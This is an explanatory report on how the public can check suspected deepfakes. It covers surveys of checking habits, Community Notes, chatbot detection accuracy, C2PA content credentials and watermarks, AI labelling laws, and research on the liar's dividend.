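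Experiments usually forbid participants to look anything up, which puts them at a disadvantage, because in daily life a viewer can check who else is reporting an event. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports how people in its 2025 survey said they would check something important that they suspected was false. The most common choice, at 38%, was a news source they trusted, followed closely by official sources and search engines. The share who would rely on publishers rises to 43% when it includes people who would look for news outlets through search or social media. Another 13% did not know what they would do.

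People aged 18 to 34 named news media and official sources about as often as older people did, but were much more likely to also name other users' comments, social media and chatbots. People with little formal education or low incomes were less likely to name any of the main sources. The least prepared were the fifth of respondents who could not say where they stood politically, the group that already takes the least part in politics. In that group, 29% had no idea how they would check.

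These are survey answers, and the institute warns that people overstate how often and how carefully they check. In Pavão's experiment, where judging images was the only task, participants took about seven seconds per image on average, too little time to look up a government website. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described the difficulty in the lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026): "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it." Wihbey's *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (2025) argues that many online viewers have stopped caring whether content is authentic. That may be true of entertainment, but it is harder to reconcile with the survey, in which more than half of respondents said they worried about what is real and fake in online news.

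In a December 2025 survey, 44% of US adults said individuals should be most responsible for knowing how to check the news (Pew Research Center, *44% of adults say individuals should be responsible for ensuring they know*). That is a reasonable view about a disputed quotation that anyone can search for, but a citizen can do little to check a seven-second video from a country whose government has cut off the internet.

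People name official sources about as often as news organisations as places to check information. A government site is the right place to confirm an election date or a flood warning, but it is not an independent source on a clip that implicates the government's own soldiers.

### Notes, replies and other people

Other users may do some of the checking. On X, volunteers can write a Community Note for a misleading post. Other volunteers rate it, and X publishes it only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. This rule prevents one political camp from labelling the other's posts on its own. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025. A published note can bring a newsroom's findings, such as the coordinates of the Minab clip, to people who would never open the article.

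The rule also takes time to satisfy. In 2024 Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that introducing Community Notes had significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts. They suggested that notes came too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest. Notes should work best on an old clip with a new caption, because anyone can follow a link to the original. They should work worst on a disputed clip or photograph with no outside evidence, such as Senator McConnell's hospital photograph, because volunteers from opposing camps have no shared evidence on which to agree.

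Some people ask strangers on the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, where users judge together whether images and videos are genuine. A crowd has an advantage over an individual, since one member may recognise the street and another may know what the uniform should look like. The full title of *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) adds "For Now". If a generator leaves no visible flaws, having more people look at the image or video doesn't help.

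Others turn to a single expert. The Nation (2026) profiled a video creator named Carrasco, who explains to viewers why he thinks a clip is genuine or AI-made. He has more than a million followers across several platforms and estimates he gets 20 to 25 requests a day. His videos can teach far more people than he could answer individually, but viewers who trust his verdict without following his reasoning are relying on him as they would on a newspaper.

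### Asking a chatbot

The share of people in six countries who use generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026). People who get news from chatbots use them to summarise stories, get more detail or just see the headlines, according to the institute's *Our podcast* (2026).

The best AI models now beat most people at telling real pictures from fakes when the pictures are clean. Kim and colleagues tested 19 models on the portraits their human participants had judged, and averaged each model's accuracy on real and fake pictures. In June 2026 the best models only matched people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, above every human age group. A 65-year-old with access to that model could judge a profile picture far more accurately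 than by eye.

Scores varied widely between models, however, and neither a familiar brand nor a high price guaranteed accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also called 23% of the real photographs AI. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, called 68% of the real photographs AI. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick erred the other way, catching only 9% of the pictures made by ChatGPT. A user who uploads a genuine photograph and gets the answer "AI-generated" has no way of knowing whether the model tends to make that mistake. People in every age group, by contrast, made the two kinds of mistake about equally often.

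The models' answers were also unstable. The researchers gave each model four correctly labeled example pictures before the test, then repeated the test with different examples. Over six runs, the models changed their verdict at least once on about one picture in four, partly because of the examples and partly at random. Their reasons fit their verdicts even when the verdicts were wrong. A model can confidently cite unnatural skin in a picture of a real face, so such an explanation is poor evidence that the picture is fake. All of these models now have successors, which may not lean the same way.

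Pictures in a feed are rarely in their original form. The 2025 image study also tested ten chatbot models of that time. GPT-4o caught 96% of the AI images in their original form, but 79% after repeated forwarding through apps and 69% after someone had printed and scanned them or photographed them on a screen. In the last case, its accuracy on genuine pictures also fell, from 93% to 77%. Even so, GPT-4o, which is now outdated, was a better judge of forwarded images than the people in the study, who caught less than half of the fakes before they had any practice, even among everyday scenes.

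It is less clear whether people or software judge video better. The Florida researchers reported that people outdid AI detectors on deepfake videos, and a co-author, Cahill, suggested that the extra context in video helped them. In the DF26 test, which used newer fakes, purpose-built detectors struggled too, often scoring near chance. But the LTX clips that fooled people most were among the easier ones for some detectors, so software can sometimes pick up traces that people miss.

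Chatbots help amateurs most by suggesting where a photograph was taken, a task that used to take an investigator hours of looking at maps. The suggestion may be wrong, as it was for the Glasgow fire, but anyone can check it by opening a street-level map and seeing whether the station, the shopfronts and the road markings match. Nobody can check an unexplained estimate that a face is 80% likely to be synthetic. Chatbots are most useful to citizens when they supply a lead that the citizen then checks, such as a place, an earlier copy of the clip or the name of a report.

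The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* argues that people who get an answer instead of a link have less reason to click, and rarely check the sources behind it. Of those who do click, 44% do so to verify facts, but the sources don't always support the answer. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with the sourcing. Models have improved since then, but a viewer who never opens the source would not notice the difference. Grok's wrong date for Senator McConnell's photograph made a rumour already going round on X look as if it had been independently checked.

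### How much do the fakes persuade?

Failing to spot a fake may matter less than it seems to, because it does not necessarily change a person's important opinions. Ternovski and colleagues' 2022 review of the experiments found little sign that deepfakes were especially damaging in American politics. Two studies had found no evidence that people believed the content, and a third found deepfakes about as persuasive as false text. A Dutch experiment found modest effects in a subset of participants. AlgoSoc's opinion article *Not Just Fake News* (2026) similarly concludes from more recent work that deepfakes can mislead, but not necessarily more than a written falsehood or an old picture out of context.

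Any harm may also be brief. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes experiments in which fabricated videos made viewers think worse of politicians even when the viewers realised the videos were fake. Most of the ill feeling faded within a week. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but did not improve the politicians' reputations.

Evidence from real campaigns has also been reassuring so far. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They judged that half had no deceptive purpose, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. In their view, the supply of falsehoods was never what limited misinformation, because partisans who want a damaging story will accept a crude one.

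Most people also don't believe a stranger's clip on sight. They rely on sources they know. In the University of Oxford's account of the 2026 Digital News Report, lead author Jim Egan writes that people "continue largely to trust news providers they are most familiar with" (University of Oxford, 2026). The same account reports that trust in news overall had fallen to a ten-year low, so this habit protects fewer people than it once did. It also makes people more likely to believe false material from a trusted name, such as a president holding up a misdescribed photograph.

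The experiments also have limits. Those that Ternovski and colleagues reviewed date from 2021 or earlier, when making a convincing face swap took training footage and some skill. They usually showed people one video, once, in a survey. An experiment the size of the Romney study, with two groups of about 960 people, can reliably detect a shift in a yes-or-no answer only if the shift is around six percentage points or more, but a one-point shift can decide a close election. Even an effect that fades within a week can hurt a candidate if the fake appears two days before the vote.

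Persuasion is also only one possible harm. If people respond to forgery by dismissing the genuine clip of the soldiers, an experiment that measures belief in fakes will record a success, because nobody was fooled. Election studies measure whom voters support, and seldom whether they could establish what their government had done. Catalogues of deepfakes, such as Kapoor and Narayanan's, include only the fakes that somebody has identified, and the volunteers who watched the LTX clips could not tell those clips from real footage.

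## Content credentials and watermarks as a public means of checking

Viewers who can't spot a forgery by eye could still detect it if the file carried a record of its origin. Content credentials provide this record as cryptographically signed data on a file's origin and edits. A watermark, like the hidden signal that exposed the forged McConnell picture, usually shows only whose AI tool made a file. Free software can check both, so in principle anyone with a phone could check a file's provenance, as agencies and newsrooms already can.

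The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard for content credentials. It began in 2021 as a merger of two projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC, and its steering committee includes Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Sony. In January 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain recommended the standard in a joint information sheet, the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), and advised organisations to start preparing even though it was still changing. All four agencies belong to their countries' signals intelligence services, which intercept communications.

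### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a news agency's photographer takes a picture of the soldiers in the square with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters derived from every byte of the data. If one byte changes, the hash is completely different. The camera then writes the hash into a manifest, a block of data that also holds details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the manifest with a private key. Only someone who holds that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate in the file links the public key to a name, such as the camera maker's or the news agency's, and the authority that issued the certificate vouches for the link.

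An editor then crops and brightens the picture. This changes the data, so the first hash no longer matches. If the editing software supports the standard, it computes a new hash, then writes and signs a second manifest that lists the edits and points back to the first. The agency can sign again when it publishes.

The reader's software computes the hash of the file it received and compares it with the one in the latest manifest. It checks the signature with the public key, then checks that the certificate comes from an authority on its list of trusted issuers. If every step succeeds, the reader can see who signed the picture and what they recorded about it. If somebody retouched the picture after the last signature, the hashes differ, and if that person also rewrote the manifest to hide the change, the signature check fails. The four agencies compare the result to the nutrition label on food.

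### Watermarks and durable credentials

A manifest is attached to the picture, so a screenshot does not include it. To add a watermark, the generator adjusts the picture's pixels in a pattern too faint to see, and a matching detector looks for that pattern. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, but it carries much less information than a manifest. It can show that a certain company's tool made or altered the picture, but it cannot list the edits or name the photographer.

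Watermarks can also become undetectable when a picture is copied or edited. EBU Spotlight reports that Google's detector missed a Google-made picture after someone photographed it on a screen. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. People have also published tools that they say remove Google's watermark.

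Durable credentials combine the two methods. The publisher adds a watermark to the picture, then hashes and signs the result as before, and stores a copy of the manifest with a fingerprint of the picture. The fingerprint is a compact description of how the picture looks and, unlike a hash, barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the file. If a social network removes the manifest, a checker can use the watermark or the fingerprint to find the stored copy. The four agencies cite experiments that recovered the manifest even from a printed photograph. Matching by appearance is approximate, so an attacker may be able to make a different picture with a matching fingerprint. Someone also has to run the store of manifests, and that operator can see what people look up.

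### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The list of edits is the signer's own account. The four agencies describe what a credential contains as "claims about the content by some entity who verifiably signs those claims" and warn that these claims cannot show whether the content is true.

A signed photograph of soldiers firing could still show a staged scene or carry a false caption. A forger could also use a signing camera to photograph an AI-made picture on a good screen, and the camera would sign the result like any other photograph. A signature's reliability also depends on the camera's design. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III camera and revoked the certificates, after a user got the camera to sign a picture that a different camera had taken.

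Credentials therefore help with authentication, and only indirectly with verification. A signed record of when and where a clip was filmed would help expose an old clip with a new caption. Such a record would have been useful to Senator McConnell's office when people claimed its photograph was from 2023, though doubters could still have accused the staff of resetting the camera's clock.

Signing also helps people disown fakes. If a ministry signs everything it publishes, an unsigned video in its name looks suspicious. But a genuine recording leaked from inside the ministry would probably be unsigned too.

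### What a missing credential means

A missing credential currently means almost nothing, because most genuine recordings don't have one. The four agencies write that a missing credential should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since people may leave credentials off for privacy or because their equipment doesn't support them. They also warn that if the standard spreads widely, the public may come to suspect any media without credentials.

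In the cheap-forgery example, a viewer who has seen the clip thinks there is a 43% chance that the soldiers fired. Suppose that 10% of genuine clips and 1% of forged ones carry valid credentials. By Bayes' rule, learning that the clip has none lowers the viewer's estimate only to 41%. If 90% of genuine clips carried credentials, it would lower the estimate to 7%.

The viewer would be reasoning correctly in both cases, but the second viewer would wrongly doubt footage from a bystander with an old phone, or from a witness who removed the credentials for fear of the army. As credentials become more useful to everyone else, they do more harm to people who can't safely use them.

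### Where the chain breaks

Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation that was among the first to adopt the standard. The software that imported its photographers' files removed the manifests, and the organisation had to persuade the supplier to fix it. The organisation then feared that a new archive system was removing them too, but it was not. Its publishing software still doesn't support the standard, so the manifests are lost just before the pictures reach the public.

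Newsrooms can now trace their own photographs better than before, but their readers have gained nothing, so for now the technology has widened the gap it was meant to close. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that one long-established news organisation declined to take part because it considered its name its credential and thought a second one might weaken it. Schellmann and colleagues suspect that local newsrooms covering national or international stories have more to gain, provided readers understand the standard.

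Social networks regularly strip metadata from uploads, including networks owned by companies on C2PA's steering committee. In a *Washington Post* test reproduced in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms tested kept the credentials on an AI-made video or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any notice that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to read.

News organisations sometimes deliberately send photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't support the standard, because the authorities there could use the manifests to track the photographers. Their pictures then appear without credentials beside signed pictures from safer places. Footage from freelancers and bystanders is often unsigned too, including most of the clips that investigators had in Minab.

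### How much platforms label

Most people will never open a manifest, so they depend on a platform to read the marks in a file and show a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has tested how often platforms do so. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

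The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, checked in March 2026 how platforms labelled more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but labelled only 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether a file was labelled depended on which tool made it, which device uploaded it and where it was posted.

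Incompatible marking explains some of the failures. *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by the news industry standards body IPTC, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. Meta marks its pictures with a different kind of metadata. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of them, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

These tests were easy because Indicator used well-known tools and did nothing to hide where the files came from. A forger can choose a generator that leaves no marks. Advertisers also seldom disclose their use of AI. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media. Only two of those files disclosed it, as Rijo reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (2026). An unknown number of the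 flags may be mistakes, but even a high error rate would leave hundreds of undisclosed cases.

Some generator companies offer public detectors, which readers can use instead of relying on labels. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 large providers. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven did not seem to have one that the public could use. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image made with the company's own tool.

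### What labels do to belief

In a 2024 study cited by Fast Company Middle East, labels on AI-manipulated media made people less likely to believe the claims. Labels with words such as "manipulated" or "false" had more effect than labels that described only how the item was made.

But a label saying how something was made also lowers belief in true content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2024 with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. The experiments used headlines, so the size of the effect may differ for video.

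Some people miss AI labels. Pfefferkorn, in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, recounts how the television host Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake of Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that carried a prominent one.

Labels may do the most harm to people's judgments of unlabelled items. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues published experiments on fact-check warnings, the first with more than 5,000 participants. Warnings on some false headlines made people a little less likely to believe those headlines but more likely to believe false headlines without warnings, apparently because participants assumed that someone had checked the unmarked ones. The researchers called this increased belief the implied truth effect. It disappeared in a second experiment that also marked some true headlines as verified, so that unmarked headlines no longer seemed to have been checked.

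The same error could arise with AI labels. Suppose a viewer is 43% confident that a clip is real, and has read that the platform labels 67% of AI-made posts and never labels a genuine one. If the clip has no label, the viewer should become 69% confident that it is real. That would be sound if forgers used the tools in Indicator's audit. If they use a generator that leaves no marks, the missing label is not evidence, and the 26-point rise in confidence is unjustified. On Instagram, which labelled 14% of the images, the same reasoning would raise the viewer's confidence only to 47%. A platform that labels most but not all AI-made posts can therefore mislead people more than one that labels very few.

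The remedy in the second experiment was to mark true items as well. Content credentials can mark authentic recordings, but AI watermarks cannot.

### Labelling laws

Until recently, companies marked AI output only if they chose to. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required them to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that they did so. By the end of July, about 190 companies and organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*.

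IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes the commitments of signatories that provide AI systems. They will put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in their systems' output, and will try to preserve any marks in files that users upload. They will give the public a free way to detect their output. By 2 February 2027, they must also let a checker find the right detector without trying each company's in turn. The EU AI Act calls for marking that is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC notes that no existing technique meets all four criteria.

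Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The AI Act has a large gap on the platforms where most people see recordings. Platforms that only pass on other people's content do not count as deployers, the Act's word for those who use an AI system under their own authority. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* explains that the Commission's guidelines only encourage such platforms to keep the marks. The duty to label deepfakes also does not cover someone who makes one in a purely personal, non-professional capacity.

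California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU's rules. It requires AI providers with at least a million monthly users to mark their output and offer a public detector. A 2025 amendment extends the law to platforms and device makers. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer signing at the moment of capture. If companies comply, the amendment would repair the two worst breaks in the chain of provenance data, at least in California.

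China regulated earlier and gave platforms more to do. Since 1 September 2025, its rules have required AI services to put a visible label on synthetic content that could mislead people and to embed hidden data identifying the provider in the file. Platforms must check for the hidden data and label posts that contain it. If it is missing but they detect other traces of AI, they must label the post as suspected synthetic content. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

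None of these laws can do much about a forger who runs an open-source model on a private computer. Ibrahim (2026), who works for Truepic, a company that sells authentication at capture, accepts in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that forgers can use models that leave no signals or use free tools to strip out safeguards. Forgers may also be able to remove the watermarks that companies add to comply with the law. After Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text to meet the EU's rules, a developer released a tool that he says removes it, according to CREATe (2026).

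### Who else can read the record

WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video, has worked on the standard from inside C2PA. Its *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) describes C2PA as a coalition made up mainly of technology and news companies, in which civil society groups had to argue for harm assessments. WITNESS supports provenance technology, but in July 2026 it published a report, with seven fictional scenarios, on how governments and others could use content credentials for surveillance. Its *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) quotes Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS as saying that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure."

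Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario in which a documentary maker installs editing software that supports the standard and fills in her name and email address. By default, the program attaches both to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but her name is still attached to the file.

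Leaving out the name may not be enough to hide who filmed something. For example, a human rights group might remove all personal details from its footage of a war zone, but the manifest would still show which software signed it. If the group signs material published under its own name with the same software, and few others in the area use it, a government could compare the two and work out who filmed the footage.

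Checking a file may also create a record of the person who checked it. Depending on the software, a reader's device may contact an outside server to validate a certificate or retrieve a manifest, and the server can then log the reader's internet address, the time and the picture. WITNESS notes that the specifications include no way to consent to this or opt out. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* had already warned that someone could combine C2PA data with other sources to target people, for instance through police body cameras with facial recognition.

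Better design could prevent part of this. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) discusses ways to sign a file without identifying the signer. A photographer could prove that she works for a certain news agency without the agency being able to tell which of its photographers had signed, so no court could force it to reveal her name. The standard also lets people redact statements from a manifest. These methods protect the name in the file, but the war-zone group in the scenario had already removed the names, and the government identified the group from its software.

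### Trusting the issuer

The best argument that credentials give the public its own way to check where content came from is that readers would still decide whom to believe. In *We Hold These Truths*, the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, a C2PA speaker says that newspapers don't choose who trusts them. On this view, readers deserve to know that a story really came from the source they have chosen to trust.

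Signatures would be useful against impostors. The Greenland videos carried the branding of real news organisations, and a missing signature would have been a quick warning if those organisations had signed everything and the platforms had preserved the signatures. But a signature shows only who published a video, so a dishonest publisher could still sign a false one.

Suppose a bystander's phone signed the clip of the soldiers during filming, and 90% of genuine clips but only 5% of forgeries carried such a signature. A stranger's confidence in the clip would rise from 43% to 93%, the level the institution reached with its own check. The bystander would need no reputation, since the stranger would be trusting the phone maker, which usually has no stake in what the soldiers did. This would restore much of what Rini feared people would lose. Ibrahim says the technology already exists on consumer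 devices.

It would also give a few companies considerable power. Phone makers decide what their devices sign, software makers decide which authorities their programs recognise, and platforms decide whether anyone sees the result. Technology companies hold most of the seats on C2PA's steering committee, and some of them also make the generators and run the platforms that remove the manifests. A viewer who distrusts these companies will get little from their checkmark. Most viewers would still be better off than if they had to take the army's word about its own soldiers.

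That advantage depends on the issuer being independent of whoever appears in the recording. WITNESS points out that a government could require journalists to register their identities with a national authority before their work could carry valid credentials, without any change to the technical standard. Viewers would then see a checkmark on footage from state-approved journalists but not on the bystander's clip of the soldiers. If signing had become common, they would take the missing checkmark as a sign of forgery.

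## Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Even before digital signing of recordings is common, an army's spokesman can try to discredit a bystander's genuine clip by claiming, without evidence, that AI made it. If viewers then doubt the clip, the army benefits from the liar's dividend, the advantage of falsely calling genuine evidence fake.

*Deep Fakes* (2019), by the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, describes two ways the technology helps people deny the truth. The accused can forge evidence of innocence, such as altered footage. Chesney and Citron consider this risky, though less so where neither journalists nor anyone else can expose the forgery. The accused can also call a genuine recording a deepfake. This is easy to do, and it works better as people learn more about deepfakes, so the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". The experiment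 in which a general warning made Americans doubt a real clip of Mitt Romney supports this last point.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability that anyone can calculate. Imagine a voter who sees a genuine, unsigned recording that has passed whatever check she uses. The dividend is the chance she should still give to its being fake:

dividend = F(1 − s) / [F(1 − s) + G(1 − f)]

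When a politician calls a genuine recording fake, his dividend is the probability a viewer still gives to its being fake after it passes a check. Suppose, for illustration, that the check catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If the viewer believes that one such recording in ten is fake, the dividend is about 5%. If she believes that half are, it is 31%. The dividend depends on her belief even if that belief is wrong, so a politician can raise his own dividend by exaggerating how common fakes are. If signatures can't be forged, the dividend on a signed recording is zero, but widespread signing raises it on unsigned ones, such as a bystander's.

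### Denials against text and against video

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) distinguish two ways in which a politician's false claim that evidence is fake could influence voters. The first is to raise doubt by reminding people that anyone can now fake anything, so that voters in the middle no longer know what to believe. Spain's foreign minister did something like this in 2017, when he answered criticism of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photographs. The second is to rally supporters by accusing opponents of spreading the fake, which gives loyal voters a reason to stay loyal.

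Schiff and colleagues tested both in five online experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. The experiments used real scandals in which four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans no longer in office, had each said something insensitive or embarrassing. Of the participants, 11,820 read about a scandal and 3,467 watched it on video. Some then read a denial that the researchers had written in the politician's name. In four of the experiments, a comparison group saw no response. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

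Two of the experiments used the same design to compare text with video. The table shows the gain in support over staying silent, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises doubt ("anything can be faked") | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
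| Rallies supporters against opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, both denials reduced opposition to the politician when the report was written. About 44% of readers who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Opposition also fell among members of the other party, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

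Against video, blaming opponents was the only response that helped politicians, and it helped only in the November 2022 experiment. That experiment ran just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been high. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in the 2021 experiment to 8%. Each video group had only about 420 people in 2021 and 740 in 2022, too few to reliably detect a gain of 0.1, so small benefits may have gone unnoticed. The wording may also matter, because a politician who rejects a video is claiming that somebody faked it, while rejecting a written report only requires saying that it is wrong.

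Schiff and colleagues also showed some readers a fact-check that rejected the politician's denial, and the gain disappeared. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even without the fact-check the gain in that experiment was only 0.08, barely distinguishable from zero.

It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from new technology. In the one experiment that compared different answers to a written scandal, a denial that raised doubt earned 0.10 more support than an apology. It earned only 0.06 more than a plain "I never said that", a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians may have benefited about as much from lying long before deepfakes. Partisans may also not need deepfakes as an excuse to doubt a scandal. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 people,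 who were more likely to doubt a scandal about their own party regardless of the supporting evidence.

### A later test with video

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it premature to conclude that video is safe from false claims that it is fake. They pointed out that participants had found half of Schiff and colleagues' videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. Deepfakes had also improved since 2022.

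In an experiment in early 2024, people in Germany watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, and were asked to imagine finding it on social media alongside a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either a statement calling the video a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07, while those who read the apology rated them 2.97 and 3.01. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

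The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage that Schiff and colleagues found for a denial over an apology. Part of the difference between the two results probably comes from the scandal, since being drunk at work bears directly on the ability to lead. The participants had also probably never heard of either politician, whereas a Texan who knows how the speaker normally sounds would have more evidence to weigh against the denial.

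The bigger problem is that the experiment had no condition in which the politician stayed silent. An apology tells viewers that the video is real and that the politician did something wrong, so it may have lowered the ratings while the denial did nothing to raise them. Grohmann and colleagues' analysis suggests this too, since the belief that someone had manipulated the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. The sample was also small and unusual, with 182 people, an average age of 30, and 63% students.

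Participants who read an apology from one of the politicians were still unsure, on average, whether his genuine video had been manipulated. They rated it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". Some may have suspected that someone had slowed the clip down, since the question covered any technical manipulation.

The experiments give good evidence that falsely denying a written report helps a politician. For video, they support only the narrower claim that calling the clip a deepfake does a politician less damage than apologising for it. All the experiments predate the video generators Veo 3 and Sora 2. It would be more useful than either result to have a large replication that includes a comparison group in which the politician doesn't respond and that tests people who have seen what those generators can do.

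Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In July 2023 a recording spread of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two others giving their views on the 2018 revolution and its leading figures. Ardol posted that opponents had made it with AI from publicly available samples of their voices, but investigations showed it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that members of the public trusted his post less than a post based on an actual deepfake, but were more uncertain about it. His denial seems to have caused some confusion but gained him little trust.

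### Officials who blame AI

In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing objects out of an upstairs window at the White House. President Trump told reporters that it was probably AI, and added that if something really bad happened he might have to blame AI. The denial failed because his own press office, which knew what had happened, had already told journalists that the clip showed a contractor doing maintenance. If the press office had waited for him, outsiders would have had a hard time settling the question because they couldn't enter the building.

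The same week, Trump published footage of an American strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, called it AI-generated, citing an answer from Gemini. Reuters found no sign of manipulation in its initial checks. About a week later, Venezuela's interior minister accused the United States of murdering the people on board, which made sense only if the strike was real. The US military had the original footage all along, but releasing more of it couldn't have convinced the Venezuelan government, which accepted the strike as real once it preferred to condemn it.

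In June 2026, President Trump suggested that AI might have made the pictures of the bombed school in Minab. Reporters could already prove to anyone willing to look at the satellite images that the destruction was real, but they could not make him withdraw the remark.

President Emmanuel Macron's case is harder to judge. After riots across France on 17 October 2026, he criticised foreign leaders, including Trump, for exploiting the unrest, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026). *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, a commentary by Popular AI (2026), reports that he also said AI-generated images showed events that never took place. He was probably right, since newspapers had found pictures that looked fabricated, including one of a protester dressed as the Pink Panther. But there was also plenty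 of real footage of fires, looting and attacks on police, and Macron did not say which images he meant.

Nobody has shown that Macron dismissed a genuine recording. His statement could still lead people to dismiss one, because a shopkeeper with real footage of looters can't show that the president was talking about something else. Popular AI proposes that officials who call footage fake should name the clip, explain how they know, and correct themselves if they are wrong. That seems a reasonable minimum, and it would take an honest official very little effort.

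### The Netanyahu videos

Officials who tell the truth can face the same doubt. In the second week of the war with Iran, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He missed a meeting on 11 March 2026, and an AI-made video seemed to show him injured on a heap of rubble. On 12 March he gave a press briefing by video link. In a blurry still from it, his right hand appeared to have six fingers, a well-known flaw of older image generators, and people concluded that the government was using a deepfake to hide his death.

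Tuquero (2026) checked the full recording for the PolitiFact article *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* and found five fingers on each of Netanyahu's hands. The light had probably made part of his palm look like a sixth finger. Netanyahu had also answered reporters' questions during the briefing. The check was easy because anyone could open the government's video and look at the hand in more than one frame.

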